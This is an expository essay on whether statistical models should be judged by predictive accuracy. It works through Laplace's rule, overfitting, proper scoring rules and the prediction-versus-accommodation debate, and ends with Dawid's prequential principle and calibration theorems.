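# Predictive accuracy as the goal of statistical modelling, and Dawid's prequential approach to comparing models

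## Background: models, parameters and forecasts

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions for some data, indexed by one or more unobserved numbers called parameters. Each setting of the parameters picks out one distribution in the family. Statisticians use models to forecast future observations and to learn the values of parameters that matter in themselves, such as a physical constant or the effect of a treatment. They disagree about which purpose should decide between rival models. Some hold that the better model is the one that predicts observed data better, a view that A. P. Dawid made precise in 1984 under the name "prequential", short for "predictive sequential". Others hold that models are for learning parameters, and that good forecasts are at most a sign that a model does this well.

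### A coin and its parameter

Suppose that a coin lands heads with probability θ on every toss, regardless of the earlier tosses. Each value of θ between 0 and 1 defines a probability distribution over sequences of tosses. For example, the sequence heads, tails, heads, heads has probability 1/16 if θ = 1/2, and 3/4 × 1/4 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 27/256, or about 0.105, if θ = 3/4. The model is the collection of these distributions, and θ is its parameter. We can observe the tosses but not θ.

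A distribution for a whole sequence also determines a probability for each observation given the ones before it. For this reason, *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2018) describes a model as a set of prediction strategies, one for each value of the parameter. In the coin model, the strategy for the value θ gives heads probability θ on every toss. The forecaster has many such strategies but needs one probability for the next toss.

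A plug-in forecast gets that number by estimating the parameter from past data and treating the estimate as true. The usual estimate is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ under which the observed data are most probable. After k heads in n tosses, it is k/n. The method works well enough after a thousand tosses but badly at the start. Before the first toss, k/n is 0/0, so there is no forecast, and if the first toss lands heads, the forecast probability of heads on the second is 100%.

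Bayesian forecasters begin with a prior, a probability distribution over θ that expresses what they believe before seeing data. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior by multiplying the prior at each θ by the probability of the data given that θ, then rescaling the result to total one. The Bayesian predictive distribution is the average of the forecasts from all values of θ, weighted by the posterior.

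### Laplace's rule

With a uniform prior, under which all values of θ are equally likely at the outset, the average has a simple form. A particular sequence with k heads in n tosses has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so the posterior is proportional to that expression, and the forecast of heads is the posterior average of θ:

P(heads next) = ∫ θᵏ⁺¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ ÷ ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

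A standard result gives ∫ θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ dθ = a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. The numerator is therefore (k + 1)! (n − k)! / (n + 2)! and the denominator is k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves

P(heads next) = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any toss and 2/3 after one head. After 70 heads in 100 tosses it gives 71/102, or 69.6%, close to the plug-in figure of 70%.

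The rule amounts to adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record and then taking the frequency of heads. Eric Neyman's blog post *An elegant proof of Laplace's rule of succession* explains where the two extra tosses come from, without any integrals. Neyman places n + 2 points at random on a circle and picks two of them at random, called Z and P. The clockwise stretch from Z to P stands for θ. Each of the other n points is a toss, which is heads if the point falls in that stretch and tails if not. If k of them are heads, they cut the stretch into k + 1 arcs, out of n + 2 arcs on the whole circle. A new random point is equally likely to fall in any arc, so it lands heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), as if Z were an extra head and P an extra tail.

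*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces the argument from Thomas Bayes, whose essay appeared posthumously in 1764, to Laplace, who reached his own solution a decade later. Laplace's notorious illustration was the sunrise. Taking recorded history to be five thousand years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise again tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. He added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons, a remark his critics tended to omit. The rule is only as good as the model and prior behind it, and treating sunrises as coin tosses ignores most of what people know about the sun.

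Laplace's rule can also be seen as a plug-in forecast that estimates θ as (k + 1)/(n + 2). Van Erven and colleagues point out that the plug-in and Bayesian methods coincide here. In general, their forecasts are only similar.

### Why fit flatters a model

A model can closely match the data used to fit it and still predict new data badly. For example, suppose the true value of a quantity y is 0 at every x, and each measurement of y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Three measurements, at x = 0, 1 and 2, give 1, −1 and 1. The constant that fits them best by least squares (the smallest total of squared errors) is their mean, 1/3, and its average squared error on the three points is 0.89. The parabola y = 2x² − 4x + 1 passes through all three points, so its error on them is zero.

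If we measure again at the same three places, the expected squared error is 1.11 for the constant and 2 for the parabola. At x = 3 the parabola gives a forecast of 7 for a quantity that never exceeds 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) notes that some polynomial of degree n passes exactly through any n + 1 points, provided no two share the same x. Adding enough parameters therefore always makes a perfect fit possible. The parabola here is overfitting, which means that it fits the noise along with whatever pattern there is.

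In simple cases, we know how much a model's error on the data used to fit it understates its error on new data. Suppose we forecast each of n independent measurements with noise variance σ² by their mean. The expected average squared error on those measurements is σ²(1 − 1/n), because the mean was fitted to them. On fresh measurements it is σ²(1 + 1/n), because the error in the mean adds to the noise. The gap is 2σ²/n. According to *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021), Bradley Efron named this gap "optimism" in 1986. Rosset and Tibshirani's *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) gives it as 2σ²p/n for least squares with p coefficients, when the fresh measurements are taken at the same inputs as the old ones. The parabola has p = 3, n = 3 and σ² = 1, so its optimism is 2, which equals its expected error on fresh measurements because it fits the original three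 points exactly.

Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, show the same thing in a simulation. They generated time series in which each value depended on the previous three, and fitted models that used from one to fifteen previous values. The error on the fitted data fell steadily as the number of previous values rose to fifteen, but the error on new data was lowest at three.

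A model that fits its training data perfectly can still predict well. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) considers rules that pass through every training point, yet whose error at new inputs approaches the best achievable as data accumulate. At the training inputs, the same rules' error on fresh measurements remains σ² above the minimum. Error on the data used for fitting is poor evidence that a model will predict either well or badly. The remedy is to score the model on observations it has not yet used, either by leaving some out of the fitting (cross-validation) or by forecasting each one before it arrives.

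### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. Two common rules are squared error, also called the Brier score, and log loss. If p is the forecast probability of heads, and y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the Brier score is (p − y)². Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A forecast of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit whichever way the coin lands. The loss is two bits if the forecast gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/4, and infinite if it gave it a probability of zero. A plug-in forecaster who announces a 100% chance of heads after seeing one head will therefore have an infinite loss if the next toss is tails.

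For the earlier sequence heads, tails, heads, heads, Laplace's rule gives the four outcomes the probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, in order. Their product is 1/20, so the total log loss is 4.32 bits. Forecasting 1/2 throughout would have given a loss of 4 bits. The value θ = 3/4, fitted to the four tosses afterwards, gives a loss of 3.25 bits, but it could not have been used to forecast them because it is calculated from their outcomes.

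A scoring rule should also give forecasters no reason to misreport what they believe. Absolute error, |p − y|, fails this test. A forecaster who believes that heads has probability 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a scoring rule as proper when, if outcomes follow a distribution q, no forecast has a lower expected penalty than q. The rule is strictly proper when every other forecast has a higher expected penalty.

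For log loss the proof takes two lines. It uses the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, and the sums run over the outcomes y that q considers possible:

expected loss of p − expected loss of q = −Σ q(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)]

≥ −Σ q(y)[p(y)/q(y) − 1] = 1 − Σ p(y) ≥ 0.

Equality holds only when p = q, so log loss is strictly proper. Squared error is also strictly proper, because for a coin with true probability q, the expected squared error of a forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at p = q.

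Propriety also explains the appeal of the Bayesian forecast. Given the model and the prior, the posterior average is the forecaster's probability for the next observation, so no other forecast has a lower expected log loss when the expectation is calculated with that probability. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (Clarke and Yao, 2023) gives the formal version. The guarantee depends on the model and the prior, and no longer holds if the model is wrong.

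Under any proper rule, the true distribution is the best forecast. But two proper rules can rank a pair of wrong forecasts differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that even an infinite amount of data does not remove this disagreement. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1%, and one forecaster always gives it 0.01% while another always gives it 5%. Relative to a forecast of 1%, the 0.01% forecast has a lower expected excess squared error than the 5% forecast (0.0001 against 0.0016) but a higher expected excess log loss (0.052 bits against 0.036), because log loss heavily penalises a forecast of near zero when the event occurs.

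### Wrong models and the two kinds of consistency

A model is misspecified when it does not contain the distribution that produced the data. The coin model is slightly misspecified for real coins. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 tosses by 48 people. Heads came up 175,421 times, so the estimate of θ is 0.5001, which gives no sign of a problem. But people tossed the coins in runs of about a hundred, starting each toss after the first from the side on which the coin had just landed. The coin landed on its starting side 50.8% of the time, so successive tosses were not independent, and no value of θ in the simple model can represent that dependence. Adding a single parameter for the same-side tendency would still not capture the variation between people, whose observed same-side rates ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%.

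When a model is misspecified, meaning that no parameter value gives the true distribution, the maximum likelihood estimate still normally converges to the parameter value with the smallest expected log loss as data grow. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, observe that the Bayesian posterior generally concentrates around the same value. The Bayesian forecast then becomes much like a plug-in forecast, with hardly any allowance for the chance that the whole family is wrong.

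When the model contains the true distribution, statisticians ask whether an estimator is consistent, meaning that the probability that it lies within any given distance of the true parameter value tends to one as the data grow. For independent tosses, both k/n and (k + 1)/(n + 2) are consistent, and they never differ by more than 1/(n + 2).

A method for choosing between models has selection consistency if, whenever the true model is among the candidates, the probability of choosing it tends to one as the amount of data grows. Suppose the candidates are a fair-coin model, with θ fixed at 1/2, and a model with θ free. If the coin is fair, both models contain the truth, and by convention the smaller one counts as the true model. Choosing the model with the best fit is not consistent here, because the free model fits better unless exactly half the tosses are heads, in which case the two fit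 equally well.

Even a selection-consistent method may not choose the best forecasting model at a given sample size. Ding and colleagues simulated series in which each value depended on the previous ten. The true model predicted best with 2,000 or 3,000 observations, but a smaller, false model did better with 100 or 500 because ten coefficients were too many to estimate well from so little data.

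There are three positions to examine on how a model should be judged. Dawid holds that it should be judged by its accumulated forecasts, each made before the observation it concerns. Under a rival predictive view, the criterion is only the expected accuracy of the next forecast once all the data are in. Van Erven and colleagues report that methods of Dawid's kind are usually selection-consistent, whereas leave-one-out cross-validation, which belongs to the rival view, often is not but typically predicts better. The third position is that a model should be judged by what we can learn from it about its parameters.

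## The case for judging a model by its predictions

Dawid and other predictivists disagree about which forecasts should count, but they give the same reasons for judging a model by its forecasts. They argue that we can check a forecast against observations but can't check a claim about a parameter that way, that a false model can still forecast well, and that statisticians from opposing schools can accept forecasts as a common test. How much these arguments establish depends on whether we treat prediction as a test of models, the main goal of modelling, or the only goal.

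### Claims that observation can check

In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*, Vovk and Shafer (2023) asked Dawid how he saw the role of prediction in statistics. He asked in reply "what's the point of making inferences about an unknown mean" if we will never know whether we got it right. He wanted statisticians to make statements that others can test, which means statements about observable quantities. He also recalled that Dennis Lindley, his supervisor at University College London, advised him to concentrate on the Roman letters, which by convention stand for data (such as x and y), and not the Greek ones, which stand for parameters (such as θ).

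Lindley had invited the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti to lecture at the college, and Dawid counts those lectures as a major influence. *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity* (Dawid, 2018) describes de Finetti as a positivist about probability. On this view, probabilities have meaning only for events and quantities that we can observe, and the main aim of statistical inference is to give probabilities for quantities not yet observed. De Finetti also held that a probability is one person's degree of confidence, given what that person knows, rather than a feature of the external world, so for him a coin has no true θ to estimate.

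De Finetti could still explain why forecasters use θ. Suppose that you think the order of the tosses is irrelevant, so that you give the same probability to any two sequences with the same number of heads. Your probabilities are then called exchangeable. De Finetti proved that if you hold this view of an endless series of tosses, your probability for any particular sequence with r heads in n tosses must have the form

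P(sequence) = ∫ θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ dF(θ), with the integral running from 0 to 1,

where F is some probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. You therefore forecast exactly as if the coin had an unknown θ and F were your prior for it, although your opinions concern only tosses. Laplace's rule is the case in which F is uniform. It gave the sequence heads, tails, heads, heads a probability of 1/20, and it gives heads, heads, heads, tails the same probability, since 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. The parameter here is a device for calculating forecasts.

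Others reached similar conclusions from more practical work. In 1920 Karl Pearson framed the fundamental problem of applied statistics as a question about forecasts: after p successes in n trials, what is the probability of r successes in m more? Dawid also mentions John Aitchison and Ian Dunsmore, whose book on statistical prediction analysis he admired, and the American statistician Seymour Geisser. *A Conversation with Seymour Geisser* (Christensen and Johnson, 2007) traces Geisser's interest to his work on classification around 1960. The usual method drew a line between two groups and assigned each individual to one side. Geisser noticed that a Bayesian could give each individual a probability of belonging to either group, which is a forecast about something observable. He recalled that when he presented the general view at a conference in 1970, people were interested in "parametric inference,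 period".

Geisser (1975), in *Predictivism and Sample Reuse*, argued that statistics put too much emphasis on estimating parameters and too little on predicting observable quantities. He suspected that estimation appealed to statisticians partly because observations can rarely expose a bad estimate. Prediction is riskier for the statistician, because "a sly client" can hold back a random part of the data and privately check the predictions against it.

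His worked example concerns survival times. Suppose that the chance of surviving beyond time t after a treatment is e^(−μt), where μ is an unknown rate. A parametric analysis would report an estimate of μ. Geisser averages over μ instead, using a prior proportional to μ^(δ−1)e^(−γμ), where δ and γ are numbers that the analyst chooses. If N patients have survived for a total of S years, the chance that the next patient survives beyond t is

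[(S + γ)/(S + γ + t)]^(N+δ).

For example, with δ = 2, γ = 4 and ten patients whose survival times total 20 years, the next patient's chance of surviving beyond five years is (24/29)¹², or 10.3%. The plug-in forecast, from an estimated rate of 0.5, is 8.2%. Geisser recommended also choosing the prior by what it predicts before any data arrive. This prior gives a patient an even chance of surviving beyond 1.66 years and a 20% chance of surviving beyond five. A doctor can judge whether those chances sound right more easily than whether δ should be 2.

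A difficulty with this argument is that the patient surviving for six years would not show that 10.3% was the wrong probability. We can observe whether the event happened, but we cannot observe its correct probability, if it has one, any more than we can observe a mean. In a 1962 passage that Dawid quotes, de Finetti agreed that no fact can prove or disprove a belief, but said that comparing probabilities with events could influence his later judgements. We can therefore use outcomes to score forecasts but not to prove them right or wrong, and we need many scores to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

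The line between parameters and observables is also less sharp than the slogan about Greek letters suggests. Geisser treated the speed of light as potentially observable because we can measure it with some error, and he treated the total of a finite population the same way. He objected to parameters that exist only inside a model. Even when a mean is such a parameter, the average of the next million measurements is observable and, if the model is right, will almost certainly be very close to that mean. Estimating the mean is then nearly the same as forecasting the average.

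### Forecasting with a false model

Geisser told Christensen and Johnson that a description of a process "will never be true", whereas a prediction either comes true or does not. If no model is true, we can still choose between models by comparing how well they forecast.

Suppose, to simplify, that in the coin tosses described earlier the chance of landing on the starting side was exactly 50.8% for everyone. If a forecaster knew this and saw which side each toss started from, their expected loss would be about 0.0002 bits per toss lower than that of someone who always forecast 1/2. Over all 350,757 tosses, the difference adds up to about 65 bits, which is overwhelming evidence against the fair-coin model, even though the model's error hardly matters to anyone forecasting a single toss.

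Maximum likelihood estimates still mean something when the model is false, because they normally approach the parameter value with the smallest expected log loss. A defender of estimation can cite this result, but it defines the target of estimation by how well the model forecasts with that value.

The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober developed this argument in 1994. They defined a model's predictive accuracy as how well we can expect it to fit new data from the same source after we have fitted its parameters to old data. Making predictive accuracy the goal explains why scientists should ever prefer a simple model. The parabolas y = ax² + bx + c include every constant, because a and b can both be zero, so the parabola model contains the truth whenever the constant model does. If we wanted the model most likely to contain the truth, we could never prefer the constant model. But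 the constant model can predict better, as it did in the earlier example of three noisy measurements. (A Bayesian can avoid the problem by comparing the constants with only those parabolas that are not constant.) Forster and Sober used the argument to defend Akaike's criterion, which estimates predictive accuracy from the data used for fitting.

Their definition assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old, so it still relies on a true distribution, even if no candidate model contains it. Dawid rejects this assumption, and told Vovk and Shafer that he does not believe in a data-generating process and thinks "there's just data". Clarke and Yao accommodate both views by sorting problems into classes. In some, one of the candidate predictors is right, at least in the long run. In others, a best predictor exists but is out of reach. In what they call M-open problems, no best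 predictor exists. One of their examples is the complete works of Shakespeare treated as a sequence of letters, which no analysis could continue into a 155th sonnet. In an M-open problem we cannot speak of a model's expected accuracy, but we can still score the forecasts it made.

### A test that rival schools can share

Bayesians and their critics disagree about what a probability means, and so about what an interval for a parameter means. This disagreement matters less for forecasts, because both sides can check whether the next observation fell inside the interval. Suppose we have four measurements from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean. The next measurement differs from their average by a normally distributed amount with variance 1 + 1/4, so an interval extending 2.19 either side of the average gives a 95% forecast. A classical statistician takes the 95% to be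 the proportion of intervals that would contain the fifth measurement if we repeated the whole procedure, drawing five new measurements each time. A Bayesian with a flat prior for the mean gets the same interval, but takes 95% to be the probability that the fifth measurement will fall inside it, given the four already seen.

Geisser's 1975 paper describes a test that works for any method of prediction, whether it uses a prior, a classical model or a rule with no probability model. We split the data at random, construct each predictor from one part, and compare the predictors' errors on the other. Clarke and Yao add that testing how well a model fits the data is a poor substitute. Once we admit that all the models are false, so many may pass a test of fit that their predictions cover too wide a range to be useful.

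However, the test is not entirely neutral. The schools must first agree on a scoring rule, since even proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently. Log loss also cannot score anyone who gives an interval instead of a full set of probabilities. Geisser thought the classical approach to prediction was "a dead end" because it did not give him probabilities.

### Test, main goal or only goal

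People who accept these arguments differ on how central prediction should be. Ronald Christensen, one of Geisser's interviewers, suggested that the real test of a model is whether it helps us predict correctly, which leaves open what the model is for. De Finetti went further and made prediction the principal aim of inference. Geisser wanted to move the emphasis to observables but did not deny that parameters could be useful. Billheimer (2019), in *Predictive Inference and Scientific Reproducibility*, calls the usual focus on parameters "noble, but misguided" and makes the prediction of future observations the goal of modelling. Dawid took the strongest position. Comparing himself with Geisser, Aitchison and Dunsmore, he said that prediction was "all you should be doing".

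The observability argument shows that predictions can test a model, but it makes prediction the main goal only if people mostly want to know about observables. Geisser thought they did, and complained that statisticians turn a client's loosely framed question about data into a precise question about a parameter that may not exist. Some clients do care mostly about observables, such as a hospital that wants to know how long its patients will live, but others don't. Making prediction the only goal requires something like de Finetti's premise that probabilities for unobservable quantities are meaningless, which anyone who wants a posterior distribution for its own sake will reject.

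The argument from false models gives us a reason to choose between models by their predictive accuracy, but it does not show that accuracy is what we want from the model we choose. The argument from a common test gives even less support to the claim that accuracy is the goal. Two physicists who disagree about statistical method might use forecasts to decide which model to trust, and then use that model to learn the value of a constant.

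The strongest position, that prediction is the only goal, is easier to accept if we count more questions as predictive. A blog post called *Prediction isn't everything, but everything is prediction* (2024) asks whether statistical inference has any aim that we cannot describe in predictive terms, while granting that we also care about understanding how a model works. Dawid takes this approach to causes, describing the effect of a treatment in terms of what we would forecast if we gave it. But if every estimate of a treatment effect is a kind of forecast, the claim that prediction is the only goal no longer rules out much that supporters of estimation want to do. It also becomes less clear that an ordinary record of forecasts is a sufficient test, because it covers only what happened to each patient, not what would have happened under another treatment.

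### Data already in hand

So far we have assumed that the forecasts came first, but often the data already exist when someone devises a model. Scoring each observation before the model uses it does not then guarantee a test of prediction. Suppose that an analyst looks at ten coin tosses and then writes a forecasting rule that gives a 99% chance to whichever side came up on each toss. If we score the rule one toss at a time, its total log loss is 0.14 bits, compared with 10 bits for the fair-coin model. This low loss is not evidence that the rule can predict, because the analyst copied the outcomes into it.

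There are 1,024 rules of this kind, one for each possible sequence of ten tosses. A forecaster who had to commit in advance and didn't know which rule to use could average them all with equal weight. The average gives every sequence a probability of 1/1,024, for a loss of 10 bits, the same as the fair-coin model. So all of the analyst's advantage came from choosing the rule afterwards. Real analysts do something similar but less obvious when they choose variables or a prior after looking at a plot of the data.

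Philosophers use the term accommodation for fitting a theory to data already known, and they have argued for nearly two centuries about whether it is worse than prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) begins with William Whewell, who held that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes thought the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that a hypothesis that someone proposes before seeing the data usually has other reasons behind it, and that those reasons, rather than the timing, make it stronger. Karl Popper, by contrast, admired theories that made risky predictions, though he did not think a successful prediction made a theory more probable.

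The date alone does seem a strange thing to care about. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, but many philosophers count it in the theory's favour because he did not use it to build the theory. Philosophers call such evidence use-novel. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, report that philosophers now generally understand novel prediction in this sense. Geisser's sly client also relies on use-novelty, since the data held back are as old as the rest but the statistician has not used them.

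Colin Howson showed that evidence can support a theory that someone built to fit it. This refutes the most extreme view, the null support thesis, which holds that such evidence never supports the theory. Suppose we draw a ticket from an urn 1,000 times, replacing it each time, and draw a black one 700 times. We then propose that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is within three percentage points of 70%. We built this hypothesis from the data, and the data support it well. Estimating a parameter nearly always involves accommodation of this sort, and it is harmless here because we fit only one number to a thousand draws.

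Patrick Maher, however, gives an example in which predicting data supports a claim more than accommodating data already known. One person sees 99 coin tosses, recites them, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another announces all 100 outcomes in advance and gets the first 99 right. We would trust the second person's forecast for the last toss far more, even though both now make the same claim about all 100. Maher argues that this is because the second person probably has a reliable method. The probability of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, so even if we had thought the chance of such a method was one in a billion, we should now be almost certain of it. Reciting known outcomes is no evidence of such a method. John Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, agrees about the example but denies that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself.

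Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. This fits all the cases above. The urn hypothesis has one number fitted to a thousand draws, whereas the analyst's rule involves a separate choice for every toss. On this view, a successful prediction matters because it is evidence that the theorist did not just fit the noise. If we know how someone built a model, and how many others they tried first, it should not matter when they built it. In practice we often do not know, because published papers rarely list the models that failed. A successful prediction is then useful but inconclusive evidence, since chance can make an overfitted model predict well or a carefully built one predict badly.

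This reply works only if overfitting means fitting the data in a way that makes predictions worse. *What is overfitting* (2021) connects the dispute to the models mentioned earlier that fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. These models are puzzling only if we expect simpler models to predict better.

Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that data are less likely to be fabricated when a theory accommodates them than when it predicts them. A scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a reason to make the data agree with it, but one who starts from the data can change the theory instead. This argument concerns how far we should trust the data, so it does not justify a model that overfits trustworthy data.

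Scoring observations in order ensures that a model's parameters are not fitted to a toss before it is forecast, but the analyst can still use that toss to choose the model. One remedy is to fix the model and test it on data that nobody looked at when building it. Another is to make the choice of model part of the forecasting rule, so that each forecast comes from a candidate chosen using only the earlier tosses. Such a rule would gain nothing from the 1,024 candidates above, because before each toss half of the candidates with perfect records would favour heads and half would favour tails. The analyst would still have to draw up the list of candidates without looking at the data.

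## Dawid's prequential principle

Dawid's prequential principle is that we should judge a forecasting system only by the forecasts it actually issued at each step and the outcomes. The system also determines what it would have forecast if the earlier data had been different, but those hypothetical forecasts should not affect the judgement.

The idea came from applied work. Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that from about the early 1970s he met twice a year with doctors at the Royal College of Physicians who wanted to make better use of limited resources for medical tests. When they discussed predictions stated as probabilities, he began to wonder how anyone could check them. He published a paper on the problem in 1982, using weather forecasting as his example. He then set out the general approach in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984), which he wrote for the 150th anniversary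 of the Royal Statistical Society.

### The weak principle

At each step, a forecaster who knows the outcomes so far forecasts the next one and then observes it. The forecast may be a full probability distribution, an expected value, or an interval with stated odds. The forecaster may use a model or, like some weather forecasters, no explicit rule. At the end we have a list of forecasts and a list of outcomes.

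The weak prequential principle is that assessment of the forecaster should depend only on these two lists. Dawid, in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, adds that it should not depend on how a forecasting system "might have behaved for other sequences". Some ordinary statistical methods violate the principle, and Dawid and Vovk give two examples in *Prequential probability* (1999).

One way to assess a forecaster is to compare the outcomes with marginal probabilities, which the forecaster gave to each event before seeing any data. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 100 times in a row. Ann uses Laplace's rule, so her forecasts of heads are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 100/101. Ben announces the same numbers, but he reads them from a fixed list and would have done so however the coin had landed. Their records are identical, and on average their forecasts fall short of the outcomes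 by 0.042.

Their marginal probabilities are different. Before the first toss, Ann gave heads on the 50th toss a probability of 1/2, because Laplace's rule is symmetric between heads and tails until data arrive. Ben gave it 50/51. If we compare the outcomes with the marginal probabilities, the average shortfall is still 0.042 for Ben but 0.5 for Ann. This comparison is unfair to Ann because, with a uniform prior, she is certain that the long-run frequency of heads will not be exactly 1/2. She would therefore fail a test that requires the frequency to approach 1/2, even if her opinions were entirely correct.

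The other violation is an ordinary significance level, which is the probability, under the forecaster's own distribution, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. In Dawid and Vovk's example, every observation turns out to be 4. Suppose Ann and Ben both forecast the first number with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 4/3. After that, both use normal distributions with variance 1, but Ann's mean is half the previous number and Ben's is always 2. Since the previous number is always 4, their forecasts are again identical.

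The test statistic could instead be the tenth number. At the outset, Ann's distribution for it had mean 0 and variance 4/3, so a value of 4 is 3.46 standard deviations above her mean and the significance level is 0.00027. Ben's distribution had mean 2 and variance 1, so the same value is only two standard deviations above his mean and the level is 0.023. The evidence against Ann looks much stronger, although she and Ben made the same forecasts of the same data.

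Both calculations are correct. Ann would have been more surprised than Ben to learn at the start that the tenth number would be 4. But this is because of what she would have forecast after other values of the ninth number. After a 0, for example, her forecast would have had a mean of 0 and Ben's a mean of 2. Anyone who plans to use one of the two systems in new conditions might want to know which of those forecasts is better, but the record contains no outcomes to check them against.

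The weak principle is not enough by itself. Dawid and Vovk point out that it would be satisfied by a test every forecaster passes, or by one every forecaster fails. We also need some reason to expect good forecasters to pass a test and bad ones to fail it.

### The strong principle

Statisticians usually justify a test by working out how its result would vary if the hypothesis were true. Here the hypothesis is that the outcomes come from the forecaster's joint distribution. Someone who has only the record cannot do this calculation in the usual way, because the record does not reveal the whole distribution. The strong prequential principle therefore requires the test result to vary in the same way under the hypothesis whatever the forecaster's distribution is, at least approximately and with enough data. We can then look up the result in a standard table without knowing anything else about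 the forecaster.

We can also describe the hypothesis without a joint distribution. A forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, and a random device then produces rain with probability 30%. The next day the forecaster announces 60%, and the device uses 60%. Dawid and Vovk call this arrangement collusion. The forecasts are correct because the device uses them as its probabilities, but the forecaster can choose each one for any reason. A test satisfies the strong principle if it behaves the same under collusion however the forecaster chooses the forecasts.

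The tenth number fails this requirement, because under collusion its distribution depends on whether the forecaster is Ann or Ben. The total of the first n numbers comes much closer to meeting it. If Ann's distribution is correct, the total has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2√n, so the observed total of 4n is about 2√n standard deviations above the mean. If Ben's is correct, the mean is about 2n and the standard deviation about √n, so the observed total is again about 2√n standard deviations above the mean. The two results agree because the total is closely related to the forecast errors. Each of Ann's errors is the new number minus half the previous one, so her errors add up to about half the total.

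Some dependence on the forecaster's distribution is therefore harmless if it disappears as the data grow. Dawid (1991) argues in *Fisherian Inference in Likelihood and Prequential Frames of Reference* that inference methods that respect the prequential principle typically have a large-sample justification of this kind.

### Calibration

Forecasters are calibrated if, in the long run, events to which they give a 30% probability happen 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that coherent forecasters, whose probabilities all come from one joint distribution, must be certain that they will be calibrated.

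The theorem applies to any set of days we use to check the forecasts, as long as we decide whether to include each day before we know whether it rained. The decision can depend on the forecast and on anything that happened earlier. For example, we could include only days with forecasts near 30%, or only days that follow two wet days. Let p be the forecast probability of rain, and let x be 1 if it rains and 0 if not. If the set is infinite, the forecaster must believe with probability one that the average of x − p over the set tends to zero. We can't choose the days after seeing the weather, because we could then pick only dry days and make almost any forecaster look bad.

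The theorem holds because, under the forecaster's own distribution, the error x − p has an expected value of zero given everything that happened before. The errors on different days are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add. Each variance is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, so the average of n errors has a variance of at most 1/(4n). Over 10,000 days, the standard deviation of the average is at most 0.005. A stronger version of this argument shows that the average converges to zero with probability one. Since the argument works for every joint distribution, calibration satisfies the strong principle.

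Calibration over all the days together is a weak test. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, gives the example of a coin that alternates between heads and tails. Someone who always forecasts 1/2 passes the overall test, but fails if we check only the tosses that follow a head, which all land tails. Laplace's rule can fail in the same way. If the proportion of heads settles to some limit, the forecasts approach the same limit and will be calibrated overall. But if the chance of heads depends on the previous toss, they will fail on the tosses that follow a head.

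Dawid thought his theorem had "destructive implications for the theory of coherence". Suppose a forecaster gives a median for each day's maximum temperature, and 80% of the temperatures turn out to be higher. Most people would conclude that the medians were too low and raise the next one. But the forecaster chose each median to have an even chance of being too low, given everything known at the time, including the earlier failures. Under the forecaster's own distribution, whether each median is too low is like an independent toss of a fair coin, so a long run of low medians is no reason to change the next forecast.

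Few people would trust their own forecasts that much, and Dawid considered it a paradox that coherence requires them to. Updating by Bayes' theorem only shifts belief between the possibilities that a model allows, so it cannot show that the whole model is wrong. A failed calibration test can show this, because the forecaster gave that failure a probability of zero.

### Why calibrated forecasters converge

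A forecaster who passes on one set of days might fail on another. The strictest version of the test uses every set of days that a computer program could select using only past information. The forecaster gives probability one to passing on each set. There are only countably many programs, so the forecaster must also give probability one to passing on all the sets at once. This would not follow for an uncountable collection of sets. Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that he had no particular interest in computability and only wanted the countable collection to be as broad as possible.

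Suppose Ann and Ben forecast the same outcomes, a program can calculate each one's forecasts, and both are calibrated on every computable set of days. Dawid (1985) proved in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* that the difference between their forecasts then tends to zero.

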